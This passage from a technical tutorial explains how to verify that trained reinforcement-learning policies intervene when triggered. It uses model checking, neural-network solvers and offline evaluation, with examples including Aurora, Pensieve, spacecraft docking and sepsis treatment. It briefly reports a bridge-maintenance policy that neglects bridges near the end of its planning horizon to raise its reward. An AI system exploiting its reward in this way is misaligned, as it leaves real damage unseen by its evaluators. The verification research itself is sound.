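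The recursion gives a probability for every state, which is useful when the requirement has a trigger. If the trigger is a lead of two, the last column shows that this policy opens a door within one more listen 82.9% of the time and within four 93.5% of the time. The checker can require a high enough probability in every trigger state that the policy can reach, or it can average the probabilities over the trigger states, weighting each state by how often runs enter it. The average is the probability of a timely response given that the trigger has occurred.

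A similar recursion can help find the triggers. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk of each action as the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. They call a state critical if some actions exceed a chosen risk limit and others don't. In their example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. Keeping the same speed takes it to position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision, so it has to brake now. Keeping the same speed is a watching action. A checker could define the trigger as any state where every watching action is too risky but some intervening action is not.

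### When there is no deadline

Without a deadline, the recursion becomes a set of linear equations, one for each state where the policy has not yet intervened:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′).

For the policy that always listens, this reduces to x = x, which every number satisfies. The program must therefore first find the states from which no sequence of moves leads to an intervention and set their values to 0. This search needs only the connections between states, not the probabilities. It is also a quick test for passivity, because if the starting state's value is set to 0, the policy never intervenes in the model.

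The search also finds policies that become passive partway through a run. Suppose an agent opens the right door when the left side leads by two, but listens forever once the right side leads by two. This agent has a 50% chance of ever opening a door, and the search identifies the state in which it gets stuck.

For large chains, programs often apply the recursion repeatedly until the answers nearly stop changing, instead of solving the equations directly. This can give an answer that is far too low if interventions are extremely rare. A policy that opens a door with probability one in ten million at each step will eventually open one with probability 1. But the first round raises the answer only from 0 to 0.0000001, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in a million will report almost 0. The same mistake could underestimate a probability of harm. A safer program calculates a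 lower and an upper bound and continues until they are close together.

### The tiger policies compared

The same equations give the chance of opening the wrong door. Let e(m) be the chance that the agent eventually opens the tiger's door when the correct side leads by m sounds. With d = 2, the agent opens the safe door at m = 2 and the tiger's door at m = −2, so e(2) = 0 and e(−2) = 1. The other values satisfy

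- e(1) = 0.15 e(0)
- e(−1) = 0.85 e(0) + 0.15
- e(0) = 0.85 e(1) + 0.15 e(−1)

Substituting the first two into the third gives e(0) = 0.255 e(0) + 0.0225, so e(0) = 0.0225 / 0.745, or about 0.030. For any d, the solution is

e(0) = 1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)ᵈ).

To find the average number of listens, the checker adds 1 to the right-hand side of each equation and sets the value to 0 once a door is open. With d = 2, the agent opens a door if two sounds agree and is back where it started if they cancel out. The average t therefore satisfies t = 2 + 0.255t, which gives 2.68. With d = 3, the first sound creates a lead of one. Each further pair of sounds either makes the agent open a door, with probability 0.6175, or restores the lead of one, so the average is 1 + 2/0.6175 = 4.24.

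| Policy | Chance of opening the tiger's door | Average listens before opening | Chance of opening within ten listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of one | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Open at a lead of two | 0.030 | 2.68 | 0.9989 |
| Open at a lead of three | 0.0055 | 4.24 | 0.979 |
| Always listen | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

If the only requirement is that the chance of opening the tiger's door is at most 1%, both the policy that waits for a lead of three and the policy that always listens pass. If the checker also requires at least a 95% chance of opening a door within ten listens, the policy that always listens fails because its chance is 0. The other policy still passes, with a chance of 97.9%.

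If the checker raises the second limit to 99%, none of the four policies meets both requirements, but a slightly modified version of one does. The agent waits for a lead of three, except that at the tenth listen it also accepts a lead of two, so its memory has to include the number of listens as well as the lead. Its chance of opening in time rises to 99.5%, and its chance of opening the tiger's door is still only about 0.6%. So even if every policy the checker has tried fails, the requirements don't necessarily conflict.

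### Checking trained networks

A trained network needs no special treatment in this calculation, because the program only needs the network's action in each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that does this by connecting trained policies to Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool of the same name to a blood bank's orders for platelets, which expire in about five days. Each weekday, the policy orders between 0 and 30 units, then a random demand arrives. The state records the day of the week, the stock of each age, the pending order and whether an order or a demand comes next. The full decision process has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions. The chain for a network trained with PPO has only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, so 200 rounds of the recursion take fewer than 10 million multiplications.

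The trained policy has a 2.9% chance of running out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps a day). Its chance of filling the store, which risks waste, is about 1.1%. The model checker can also calculate the best result any policy could achieve, by using the best available action in each state instead of the trained policy's. The best policy for avoiding shortages has about 3 chances in 10 billion of running out, so the trained policy is far from optimal.

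A policy that never ordered anything would never fill an empty or partly filled store, so it would meet any limit on the risk of filling the store. But all its stock would expire within five days, so the shortage check would detect it. The shortage check is less informative about a policy that only occasionally orders too little.

The chance that the stock stays at five units or more until it suddenly runs out is 1.5%, about half of the total shortage risk. If the checker required the policy to order whenever stock fell below five, about half of the shortages would occur without an earlier trigger. A higher trigger level would give the policy more time to respond.

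The platelet study reports no running times, but a companion study of road bridges does (Gross, 2026, also titled *COOL-MC*). Four checks of a trained maintenance policy, with chains of about 5,000 to 28,000 states, took between 6.5 and 56.6 seconds. Four more checks, in which the software gave the policy a false reading of its position in the budget cycle, took 30 to 42 minutes each.

### Questions about inaction

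Once each state is labeled with the action the policy takes there, a checker can analyze actions in the same way as shortages or collisions. Gross calculates the expected number of steps until the platelet policy first places an order of each size. This number is infinite for six or seven of the possible sizes (the paper gives both figures), so the policy never chooses them. For another size, it is about 400 million. To detect a policy that never orders, a checker could group all orders above zero and calculate the chance of reaching any of them.

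The opposite query, whether the policy ever orders nothing, would be useless here because the blood bank can't place orders at weekends, so the answer is yes for every policy. Gross suggests asking whether the policy ever orders nothing on a Monday, but reports no result. Even a high probability of ordering nothing on a Monday wouldn't prove a fault, because a well-stocked blood bank may need no delivery. It would be more informative to calculate how likely the policy is to order nothing on a weekday when stock is low.

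In the bridge study, the policy chooses one of four options for each of three bridges every year: do nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement. It acts on at least one bridge in all 27,856 states, which rules out complete passivity but not neglect of a single bridge. In 4.1% of the states, it chooses major work on the first two bridges and nothing on the third.

The study's fallback rule is another reason for caution. If the policy chooses a plan that exceeds the remaining budget, the software carries out the first available plan instead, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units, so a full budget of 10 covers it only twice, and the software would replace the third with inaction. The labels therefore have to record the action the software carries out, not the one the network chose.

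Gross also found that the policy does less maintenance when it treats the current year as close to the end of the 20-year planning period. The policy's chance of letting a bridge fail within the period is 3.55%, but this rose to 7.5% when the software made it treat every year as one of the last four. During training, there was no penalty for failures after year 20, so the policy could increase its reward by neglecting the bridges near the end. A checker who calculates failures only up to year 20 could miss the damage this neglect causes later.

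The study of sepsis treatment includes a direct calculation of how often patients survive without treatment. The model comes from about 17,000 patient records and has 25 possible treatments, including none. Under the trained policy, 21.6% of patients survive without ever being treated. The policy's overall survival rate of 87.5% is the highest that any policy can achieve in the model, so the 21.6% figure doesn't show that it is too passive. The worst possible policy has a survival rate of 63.3%, so a policy that never treats anyone would score at least that. A checker would need the exact survival rate without any treatment to tell how much the treatments help. Gross stresses that the model is a benchmark and shouldn't guide medical practice.

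The sepsis policy chooses no treatment in 32.4% of the states. This percentage counts every state equally, however many patients reach it, so it isn't the share of time patients go untreated. A few states can also determine whether a policy meets a requirement. In Gross's study of networks whose weights a language model writes directly, a round of corrections raised one network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the network then no longer met its fuel-reserve requirement. Feedback from the model checker led to a repair.

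### Several requirements at once

When a requirement limits the probabilities of both harm and inaction, the checker can calculate each probability separately for a fixed policy and compare it with its limit. If the policy fails, the checker can use an *achievability query* from multi-objective model checking to find out whether any policy could meet all the limits together.

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car driven by a trained network. When the network's observations arrive late, a switch can hand control to a simpler, more cautious controller. Using that controller all the time could keep the car safe but make it drive badly, so they assign it a higher cost and treat that cost as one of four measures to limit. The other three concern imminent collisions,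 following too closely and leaving the lane. A set of limits that capped the cost at 2.0 and the chance of leaving the lane at 17.4% was achievable, but a slightly stricter set, with caps of 1.9 and 16.9%, was not. None of the four measures tests for inaction directly, but the cost limit restricts how much the system can rely on the cautious controller.

The tool MOPMC used a graphics processor to answer an achievability query on a model with 1.9 million states in about 16 seconds. The model checkers Storm and PRISM took 21 and 96 seconds. On a different model, MOPMC handled 100 requirements in about 2 seconds, while Storm couldn't handle ten within the 1,000-second limit.

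The solution to a query of this kind may be a random mixture of policies, and the mixture can meet the required probability of action even if one of its policies is passive. For example, an agent that waits for a lead of three in 98% of runs and listens forever in the other 2% would still open a door within ten listens 95.9% of the time, which meets a 95% minimum. The checker can find the passive policy by examining each policy in the mixture separately.

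### Large models and wrong models

Each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states. In the bridge study, each bridge has ten possible conditions, so a fourth bridge could make the model up to ten times larger. A deadline counter multiplies the number again. Building only the states that the policy can reach often makes the model much smaller, as with the platelets, but the sepsis policy can reach all 717 states of its model. Quantities such as speed or temperature vary continuously, so the checker has to divide them into steps, and the result then applies to the simplified model.

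Even an exact calculation applies only to the model. Gross used invented figures for how fast the bridges deteriorate, so the 3.55% failure rate is little guide to real bridges. In the platelet model, demand can never exceed 20 units a day. On Wednesdays, when demand averages 8, the original distribution would exceed 20 about once in 10,000 weeks. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one such Wednesday is about 0.1%, millions of times greater than the best policy's calculated risk of running out, which is 3 in 10 billion. Some of those days might not cause a shortage, but the model excludes them all, so its result can't be taken as the risk for a real blood bank.

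A small error in the model can change whether a policy passes the check. If listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 80% of the time instead of 85%, the policy that waits for a lead of three opens the tiger's door 1.5% of the time and opens some door within ten listens 94.7% of the time, so it fails both the 1% limit on harm and the 95% requirement for action. The policy meets the limit on harm only if the accuracy is at least about 82.2%, so the checker needs good evidence that the true accuracy is higher.

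Su and colleagues tested their results by changing each of the model's 20 estimated probabilities, one at a time, by up to 15%. The results varied more as the changes grew, but their medians stayed close to the original values. This test doesn't show what would happen if several probabilities were wrong at once. A stricter method is to give each uncertain probability a range and calculate the worst result the ranges allow. If listening is 83% to 87% accurate, the tiger policy has at most a 0.9% chance of opening the tiger's door and at least a 96.8% chance of opening some door within ten listens, so it meets both requirements throughout the range.

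## Proving that a neural network policy acts when it should

A checker with access to the network's weights can prove that a policy acts for every input in a continuous range, without first dividing speeds or delays into steps.

### One decision at a time

A *verification query* sets a condition P on a network's input and a condition Q on its output. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if the solver finds an input that meets P and produces an output that meets Q, and UNSAT if it proves that no such input exists. Q usually describes the forbidden behaviour, so a SAT answer provides a counterexample and an UNSAT answer proves that the network meets the requirement.

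Most solvers are designed for networks built from *ReLU* neurons. Such a neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear, and standard methods for linear inequalities answer the query exactly.

Suppose a tiny network for the tiger problem reads the lead x, which is positive when the left side leads, negative when the right side leads, and always between −3 and 3. The policy takes the action with the highest score:

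- Listen: 1
- Open the right door: max(0, x − 0.5)
- Open the left door: max(0, −0.4x − 0.5)

The simplest check against passivity is to use a solver to search for an allowed input that leads to an intervening action, with a separate query for each such action. For the right door, the solver finds that x − 0.5 exceeds 1 when x is above 1.5, and returns an input such as x = 2. For the left door, it finds no such input, because the score reaches at most 0.7, at x = −3. The network isn't completely passive, but the solver has proved that it never opens the left door.

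To check that the network responds to a trigger, the checker sets P to "x is between 2 and 3" and Q to "listening has the highest score". The score for the right door is then between 1.5 and 2.5, so the answer is UNSAT and the network always responds in this range. With x between −3 and −2, the answer is SAT, and the counterexample is a lead for the right side at which the network keeps listening.

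Two neurons have four on/off combinations, while 48 neurons have about 280 trillion. Solvers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds. For example, when x is between 2 and 3, the right-door neuron is always on and the left-door neuron is always off, so only one combination remains. Narrow input ranges are therefore much easier to check than wide ones.

If P includes inputs that never occur in use, the trigger check may raise a false alarm, but a proof still covers every real input. The check for any intervention may wrongly pass, because a single impossible input is enough to satisfy it. If P contradicts itself, no input satisfies it, so the trigger check passes vacuously. Running the query again without Q rules this out if it returns an input.

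A checker can also measure how strong the evidence must be before the policy acts. The tool in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) replaces a fixed number in a requirement with a variable and searches for the value at which the verdict changes. For the tiger network, the requirement might be that it opens the right door for every lead from z to 3. Lowering z can only make this harder to satisfy, so the checker can keep halving the interval containing that value. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width, around z = 1.5.

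These queries apply to a policy that takes the highest-scoring action. If the deployed policy samples its actions, the software turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. Most solvers can't encode softmax directly because it isn't made of linear pieces, but a linear condition on the scores can be enough. If there is one watching action and some intervening action scores at least ln 19 (about 2.94) more, the policy intervenes with a probability of at least 95%, and any other intervening actions only add to that. The checker can set Q to "no intervening action scores at least ln 19 more than watching", and UNSAT then proves the 95% rate throughout the range. SAT is inconclusive if there are several intervening actions, because together they may still reach 95%.

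### Several decisions in a row

Suppose a smoke alarm reads the last three smoke levels, each between 0 and 1, and sounds when they add up to more than 1.5. It should sound whenever the latest reading is at least 0.9, which is the trigger. A query about one decision finds a counterexample, because after readings of 0, 0 and 0.9 the total is only 0.9 and the alarm stays silent.

To allow one more step, the checker gives the solver two copies of the policy. The first reads (a, b, c) and the second reads (b, c, d), where c and d are at least 0.9 because the smoke persists. The second sum is then at least 1.8, so the alarm sounds, and the solver proves that no pair of silent decisions exists. The proof depends on the shared readings b and c. Without them, the solver could give both copies the input (0, 0, 0.9), which can't occur twice in a row.

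Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, built a tool called whiRL on this idea. The checker supplies a condition I for starting states, a *transition relation* T(x, x′) that is true when state x′ can follow state x, and a condition G for good states, in which the policy does what it should. A state here is whatever the network reads. The tool joins k copies of the network into one large network and searches for states x₁ to xₖ such that

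I(x₁), T(x₁, x₂), …, T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ), and G is false in all of them.

*Bounded model checking* covers every run of k steps, including runs with inputs no tester would think of, but it can't exclude a violation that takes more than k steps. It uses one copy of the network for each step, so if the network has n neurons, the k copies have kn, and the worst-case number of on/off combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

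The environment's responses are often too complicated to describe exactly, so Eliyahu and colleagues let T include every step that can happen and perhaps some that can't. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may contain an impossible step, so the checker should replay it in a simulator.

An ordinary test run can't refute a requirement with no deadline, but whiRL can by finding a loop. If a run returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, a deterministic policy will make the same choices again, so the run can repeat forever as long as the environment can also respond the same way. This method misses violations that never return to the same state. If the state contains a countdown, no state can recur, so the checker has to set a deadline instead.

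To prove a requirement for runs of any length, the checker can use *k-induction*, which drops the condition on the starting state. If the solver proves that every chain of k states contains a good one, wherever the chain begins, then every run reaches a good state at least once in every k steps. The smoke alarm proof with two copies was of this kind. Such a proof also shows that if the trigger condition persists, the policy acts at most k − 1 steps after the condition begins. If the solver finds a chain without a good state, the result is usually inconclusive, because the chain may start in a state that no real run reaches.

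*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) combines the two methods in a tool called whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool first looks for a violation with bounded model checking, then tries to prove the requirement by k-induction. If neither succeeds, it increases k by one and repeats both steps until time runs out.

### Aurora and the minimum sending rate

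The whiRL studies are early work, but they deal directly with policies that fail to act. One of these policies is Aurora, a learned program that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. At each step it reads three measurements for each of the last ten steps: the delay relative to the lowest delay seen so far, whether the delay is rising, and the ratio of data sent to data that arrives. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

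The solver couldn't handle Aurora's original neurons, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with ReLU neurons and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. They defined conditions as excellent if, in all ten steps, the delay was within 1% of the minimum and barely changed, and no data was lost. In the heavy-loss tests, the delay was just as low, but the sender transmitted at least twice as much data as arrived.

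| Conditions | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change the rate | No violation found up to k = 10 |
| Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 |
| Heavy loss | Lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | No violation found up to k = 8, then no answer within 24 hours |

In the counterexample for k = 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. In the counterexample for k = 1, it keeps the same rate despite heavy losses.

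The requirement to change the rate eventually was meant to catch a controller that gets stuck, but it is very weak because only an output of exactly zero at every step of the loop violates it. A controller that lowered its rate by a tiny amount each time would pass. Once Aurora reaches the minimum rate, further commands to lower it have no effect, so Aurora is idle even though it never chooses to keep its rate. The requirement to raise the rate catches this because it specifies the action Aurora should take in those conditions.

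More training of the same kind didn't help. Eliyahu and colleagues ran the queries after each of seven training episodes. The two requirements with no violation were already free of violations after the first episode, and the other two failed every time. They warn that these results apply to their retrained network and that a deployed system may include hand-written rules that override it.

### Opposite verdicts on the same requirement

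Later the same year, Amir and colleagues reported that Aurora does always eventually raise its rate under excellent conditions. Their tool proved this in a few seconds by k-induction with k = 2. It also proved, with k = 5, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss, which took about 4.5 hours.

| | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ReLU version of Aurora, retrained | One hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons |
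| History | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Allowance for delay | 0.01 | A chosen value, ε |
| Starting states | All | All |
| Search | A loop with no rate increase | Any two consecutive states with no rate increase |
| Result | Found | Proved not to exist |

The two results can't both be right for the same network, input ranges and transition relation. Repeating a loop that has no rate increase gives a chain of any length that also has none. If such a loop exists, k-induction therefore finds such a chain at every k and can never produce a proof.

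Amir and colleagues state that they proved the requirement as the earlier study had formulated it, and that the original whiRL had been unable to verify it. They do not mention the earlier counterexample. The violation they do mention is of a stricter requirement, that Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions. A controller could break that rule and still raise its rate at every second step. This doesn't resolve the conflict between the proof and the earlier counterexample, in which the rate falls to the minimum and stays there.

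Different weights are a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until their rewards were similar, and found that the versions behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. Failures to lower the rate under loss depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent loss measurements in some versions, and on the measurements' absolute size in others. A different allowance for delay or a different link between the copies could also have changed the verdict. Neither study establishes the cause. Running both queries on both networks would show whether the networks or the formulations are responsible.

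Even a correct proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate allows it to slow down overall. A controller that alternately raises its rate by 1% and lowers it by 5% satisfies "eventually raise the rate", but after 200 steps it sends at less than 2% of its original rate. A slightly different query would exclude this. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026), a positive output a multiplies Aurora's rate by 1 + αa, and a negative one divides it by 1 + α|a|, for a fixed positive α. Two steps with outputs a₁ and a₂ therefore raise the rate overall exactly when a₁ + a₂ is positive. A checker can give the solver two linked copies of the network, one for each step, and search for a case where a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rate rises over every two steps of excellent conditions.

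### Pensieve and DeepRM

Pensieve chooses the quality at which to download each four-second piece of an online video. Its input includes the number of pieces left, which falls at every step, so no state can recur. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore had to use a deadline. They required the policy to eventually choose something better than the lowest quality if every piece downloads in less time than it takes to play and at least four seconds of video are ready.

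For every k from 2 to 8, corresponding to videos of 12 to 36 seconds, whiRL found a run in which Pensieve downloaded the whole video at the lowest quality, apart from the first piece, which was downloaded at the default setting. Pensieve might still improve the quality later in a longer video. The tool found no violation of the opposite requirement, that Pensieve should eventually drop to the lowest quality when downloads are slow and little video is ready. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that both results come from the reward's heavy penalty for stalling, when playback stops to wait for data. The lowest quality is the safest choice for avoiding stalls.

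Amir and colleagues proved a related requirement, that Pensieve does not choose the highest quality when each four-second piece takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. Their queries assumed that the last eight pieces had all taken the same time to download, so the proof doesn't cover histories in which download times vary. A policy that always chose the lowest quality would also meet this requirement.

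DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to a computing cluster and has an explicit "wait" action. In the tests, the cluster had ten units of processing capacity and ten of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. Eliyahu and colleagues tested single decisions in four situations:

| Free capacity | Waiting jobs | Required decision |
|---|---|---|
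| Half | Five small | Schedule a job |
| All | One large | Schedule the job |
| None | Five small | Wait |
| None | Five large | Wait |

They report that the solver proved one requirement and found counterexamples to the other three, but they describe the proved requirement inconsistently. The number they give refers to the requirement with five small jobs and half the capacity free, yet in the same sentence they describe the proof as covering a single large job and an empty cluster.

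The later study helps with only one of these cases. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM scores scheduling the second job above waiting, however much capacity is free. If they used the same network as the earlier study, this covers the case of five small jobs. It doesn't cover a single large job, so it remains unclear whether DeepRM would leave an empty cluster idle while that job waits. Anyone with the network could check this, since the queries took only seconds.

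The broader proof also shows that DeepRM never waits when the queue is full of identical jobs, even if the cluster has no room for any of them. It passes the test for wrongful waiting in these cases only because it never chooses to wait.

### Proving that a spacecraft gets moving

When a task takes many steps, the checker can look for a quantity that measures progress and prove that it keeps falling. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. Distance alone is not enough, because a craft that is drifting away has to brake before it can come closer. They therefore required that, after some number k of steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. They measured distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, and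 speed in the same way, to keep the formulas piecewise linear.

If the craft never gets closer, its speed must fall by more than ε again and again. If it starts at 0.4 metres per second and ε is 0.01, that can happen fewer than 40 times, because speed can't be negative. So the craft must move closer at some point. A motionless craft that never fires its thrusters fails the requirement, because neither its speed nor its distance falls.

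The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 71 regions, and the solver proved the requirement in all of them. The k needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The proofs took nearly four hours in total, with an average of just over 3 minutes per region and a maximum of about 72 minutes. The regions near the target were the hardest.

Mandal and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the craft docks. A craft that swung back and forth past the target forever could meet the requirement, because it slows down on the way out and gets closer on the way back. They would also have to prove that an approaching craft keeps getting closer, which they left for later work. The argument also holds only while the craft stays within the positions and speeds they checked.

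Their original controller had two layers of 256 neurons and failed the check. Starting nearly motionless about 0.7 metres from the target, it moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. It was taking a roundabout route rather than being passive, but the requirement still failed at every k they tried. They reduced each layer to 20 neurons, rewarded approaching the target more strongly and simplified the inputs. The retrained controller flew almost straight to the target, and they verified that version. A failed proof by k-induction may therefore mean only that the policy makes progress too irregularly for the chosen measure.

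They also tried dividing the states into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If the arrows form no cycles and none leads out of the area checked, the craft must arrive. But they kept finding cycles, even with smaller cells. A cycle between cells doesn't prove that any real flight follows it, since the arrow into a cell and the arrow out of it may depend on different states in that cell.

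### Certificates of arrival

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proves, for the same docking task, that the craft arrives and stays within a speed limit on the way. The paper's simulations show why proving safety alone would not be enough. In 4,000 flights, a controller with four neurons in each of its two layers never broke the speed limit but docked only 10% of the time. One with eight neurons per layer always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 11% of flights.

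The larger controllers took at least 50 steps to dock on average. Chaining 50 copies of a controller with 40 neurons would produce a network of 2,000 neurons, which the researchers considered beyond current solvers. A *reach-while-avoid certificate* makes it possible to check one step at a time. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions, for some α > β and ε > 0:

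- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the policy's next step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at β or below and falls at every step until the craft arrives, so it can't reach α, and the craft never enters an unsafe state on the way. If V also has a lowest possible value, it can't keep falling by ε forever, so the craft must reach the goal.

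The last condition rules out passive policies. A craft that stops short of the goal stays in the same state, so V doesn't decrease and no certificate can exist.

In this study, V is also a trained network, with two layers of 30 neurons. A query about one step includes the controller once and V twice, before and after the step, so it has 160 neurons instead of 2,000.

A certificate proves that the craft arrives eventually, but the deadline it implies may be too long to be useful. The craft takes at most (β − min V)/ε steps, where min V is the lowest value of V. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth. If V never fell below −10, the value they assign to the goal, the certificate would guarantee arrival only within 110 million steps. A checker who needs a practical deadline would have to require a much larger ε relative to the range of V.

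The researchers trained V and the controller together, used the solver to find violations, and added these to the training data. With the basic method, only one of 25 attempts found a certificate within 12 hours. Fixing V's values in advance for the goal and the unsafe states made training easier, and the method then worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction.

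To cover a larger area, they trained a sequence of controllers. Each new controller steers the craft into the area where the previous controller's certificate applies, and the previous controller then takes over. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. Training and checking them took about 5.7 hours.

This process changes the controller, so it is mainly a way to build a policy that comes with a proof. To check a finished policy, the checker can freeze it and train only V. This training may fail to find a certificate even when the policy is sound.

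In smaller systems, a solver can sometimes prove that a policy reaches its target without a separate certificate. Yang and colleagues verified that policies with two layers of 20 neurons always reach the target eventually in two standard control problems. Policies trained by an ordinary method, without the group's safety framework, passed the same checks.

### Requirements over wide ranges of input

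The whiRL queries covered extreme situations, such as excellent or terrible network conditions, because the right action there is obvious. Between these extremes, it is often unknown. Zangooei and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing two decisions of the same policy. Their framework, diffRL, gives one copy of the network an input x and another copy a slightly changed input x + s, then limits how the two actions may differ. A *monotonicity* requirement changes the input in one direction. For example, if Pensieve measures a faster connection and nothing else changes, it should not choose a much lower quality.

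Each query to the solver must specify which output has the highest score in each copy, so diffRL runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six quality levels, and a pair is forbidden if a faster connection lowers the quality by three levels or more, which gives six forbidden pairs. If the solver rules out all six, the requirement holds throughout the input range.

Zangooei and colleagues note that a network with a constant output passes these tests, so the tests can't rule out a passive policy. But a monotonicity proof can extend a proof that a policy acts. Suppose the solver has shown that the policy acts on the weakest evidence that counts as a trigger, whatever its other inputs. If the solver also proves that stronger evidence never makes the policy switch from acting to waiting, the policy acts on all stronger evidence too.

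This argument fails if the requirement allows small reversals. The Pensieve tests allow a drop of two quality levels when the measured speed rises by up to 0.01 on the network's scale. Three such rises in a row could take the video from the highest quality to the lowest without breaking the rule.

For a version of Aurora that reads three steps of history, Zangooei and colleagues checked whether a small improvement in conditions could switch it from raising its rate to lowering it. When they limited each input to the middle 70% of its range, all three of their solvers proved that this couldn't happen. Because all nine inputs have to be in their middle ranges at once, these proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations by volume. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations and the other two reached no answer within the ten-minute limit.

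A network's size affects how much a solver can prove about it. Two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, earned almost the same reward during training, but solvers left about 45% fewer queries unanswered for the smaller one. Using several solvers also helped. In about 60% of the queries settled for the larger version, only one of the solvers reached an answer.

The same framework can compare two different policies. A checker could pair the trained network with a simple rule that acts promptly, then use a solver to search for inputs where the rule acts and the network waits. The network may be wrong to wait on each input the solver finds, but the checker still has to decide whether the network or the rule was right.

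### What solvers can and can't handle

Instead of returning a single counterexample, some tools try to map the whole set of inputs that lead to a forbidden action. For passivity, this would be the part of the trigger range in which the policy waits. Marzari and colleagues compare such tools on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task:

| Method | Share of the forbidden region found | Time |
|---|---|---|
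| Exact | 100% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 seconds |

The two fastest methods use sampling and give probabilistic guarantees, with errors of at most 0.06% on this task. They are useful for finding where a policy waits and roughly how often, but their maps miss about a tenth of the region. A checker who needs proof that a policy never waits wrongly can't rely on them. Running time also rises steeply with task difficulty. On a task that involves flying an aircraft back into formation, PREMAP took about 11 minutes and found 79% of the region.

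These comparisons concern single decisions. Marzari and colleagues found no standard set of test problems for proofs about several decisions in a row, so it is hard to tell whether a method that works for Aurora or a spacecraft would work elsewhere.

Policies with memory are harder still to check. A *recurrent* network carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from one step to the next, and its decision depends on this state as well as on the latest observation. The check would need the set of internal states that real histories can produce, and no efficient method is known for computing that set exactly. Most existing tools either unroll the network for a fixed number of steps or allow a larger set of internal states than can occur. With the larger set, the solver may report a wrongful wait or an intervention that no real history could cause. In the second case, a policy that is passive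 in practice would pass the check that it can intervene.

*Transformers*, the networks behind most language models, add two difficulties. Their attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of the input against one another, uses softmax and multiplies computed values, so the network doesn't split into linear pieces. They also take histories of varying length as input, and a proof about inputs of one length doesn't extend to longer ones.

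## Checking a policy from recorded data alone

In medicine and some other fields, people aren't allowed to try a new policy without evidence that it is safe, and there may be no simulator good enough to provide that evidence. The checker then has only records of earlier decisions and their results. The usual ways of evaluating a policy from these records can make a policy of never treating anyone look best.

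### Comparing decisions case by case

The simplest check is to feed the frozen policy every recorded situation in which the trigger holds and count how often it picks a watching action. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues trained a policy on hospital records and plotted its advice for one patient beside the doctors' doses. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the policy advised no treatment while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

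This check works for single decisions but not for deadlines. Suppose a policy has three hours to respond and would wait during the first. If the doctor treated the patient in that hour, the recorded blood pressure recovers, and the checker can't tell whether the policy would have acted in the second or third hour. To estimate what happens when the policy makes all the decisions, the checker has to reweight the records.

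### The importance-sampling estimate

Importance sampling can correct for an altered simulator, and it can also correct for a different decision-maker. The probability of a recorded history H is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. Let π_b be the policy that produced the records and π_e the policy under evaluation. When the checker divides the probability of H under π_e by its probability under π_b, the starting state and the transitions cancel, because they are the same for both. Only the action probabilities remain:

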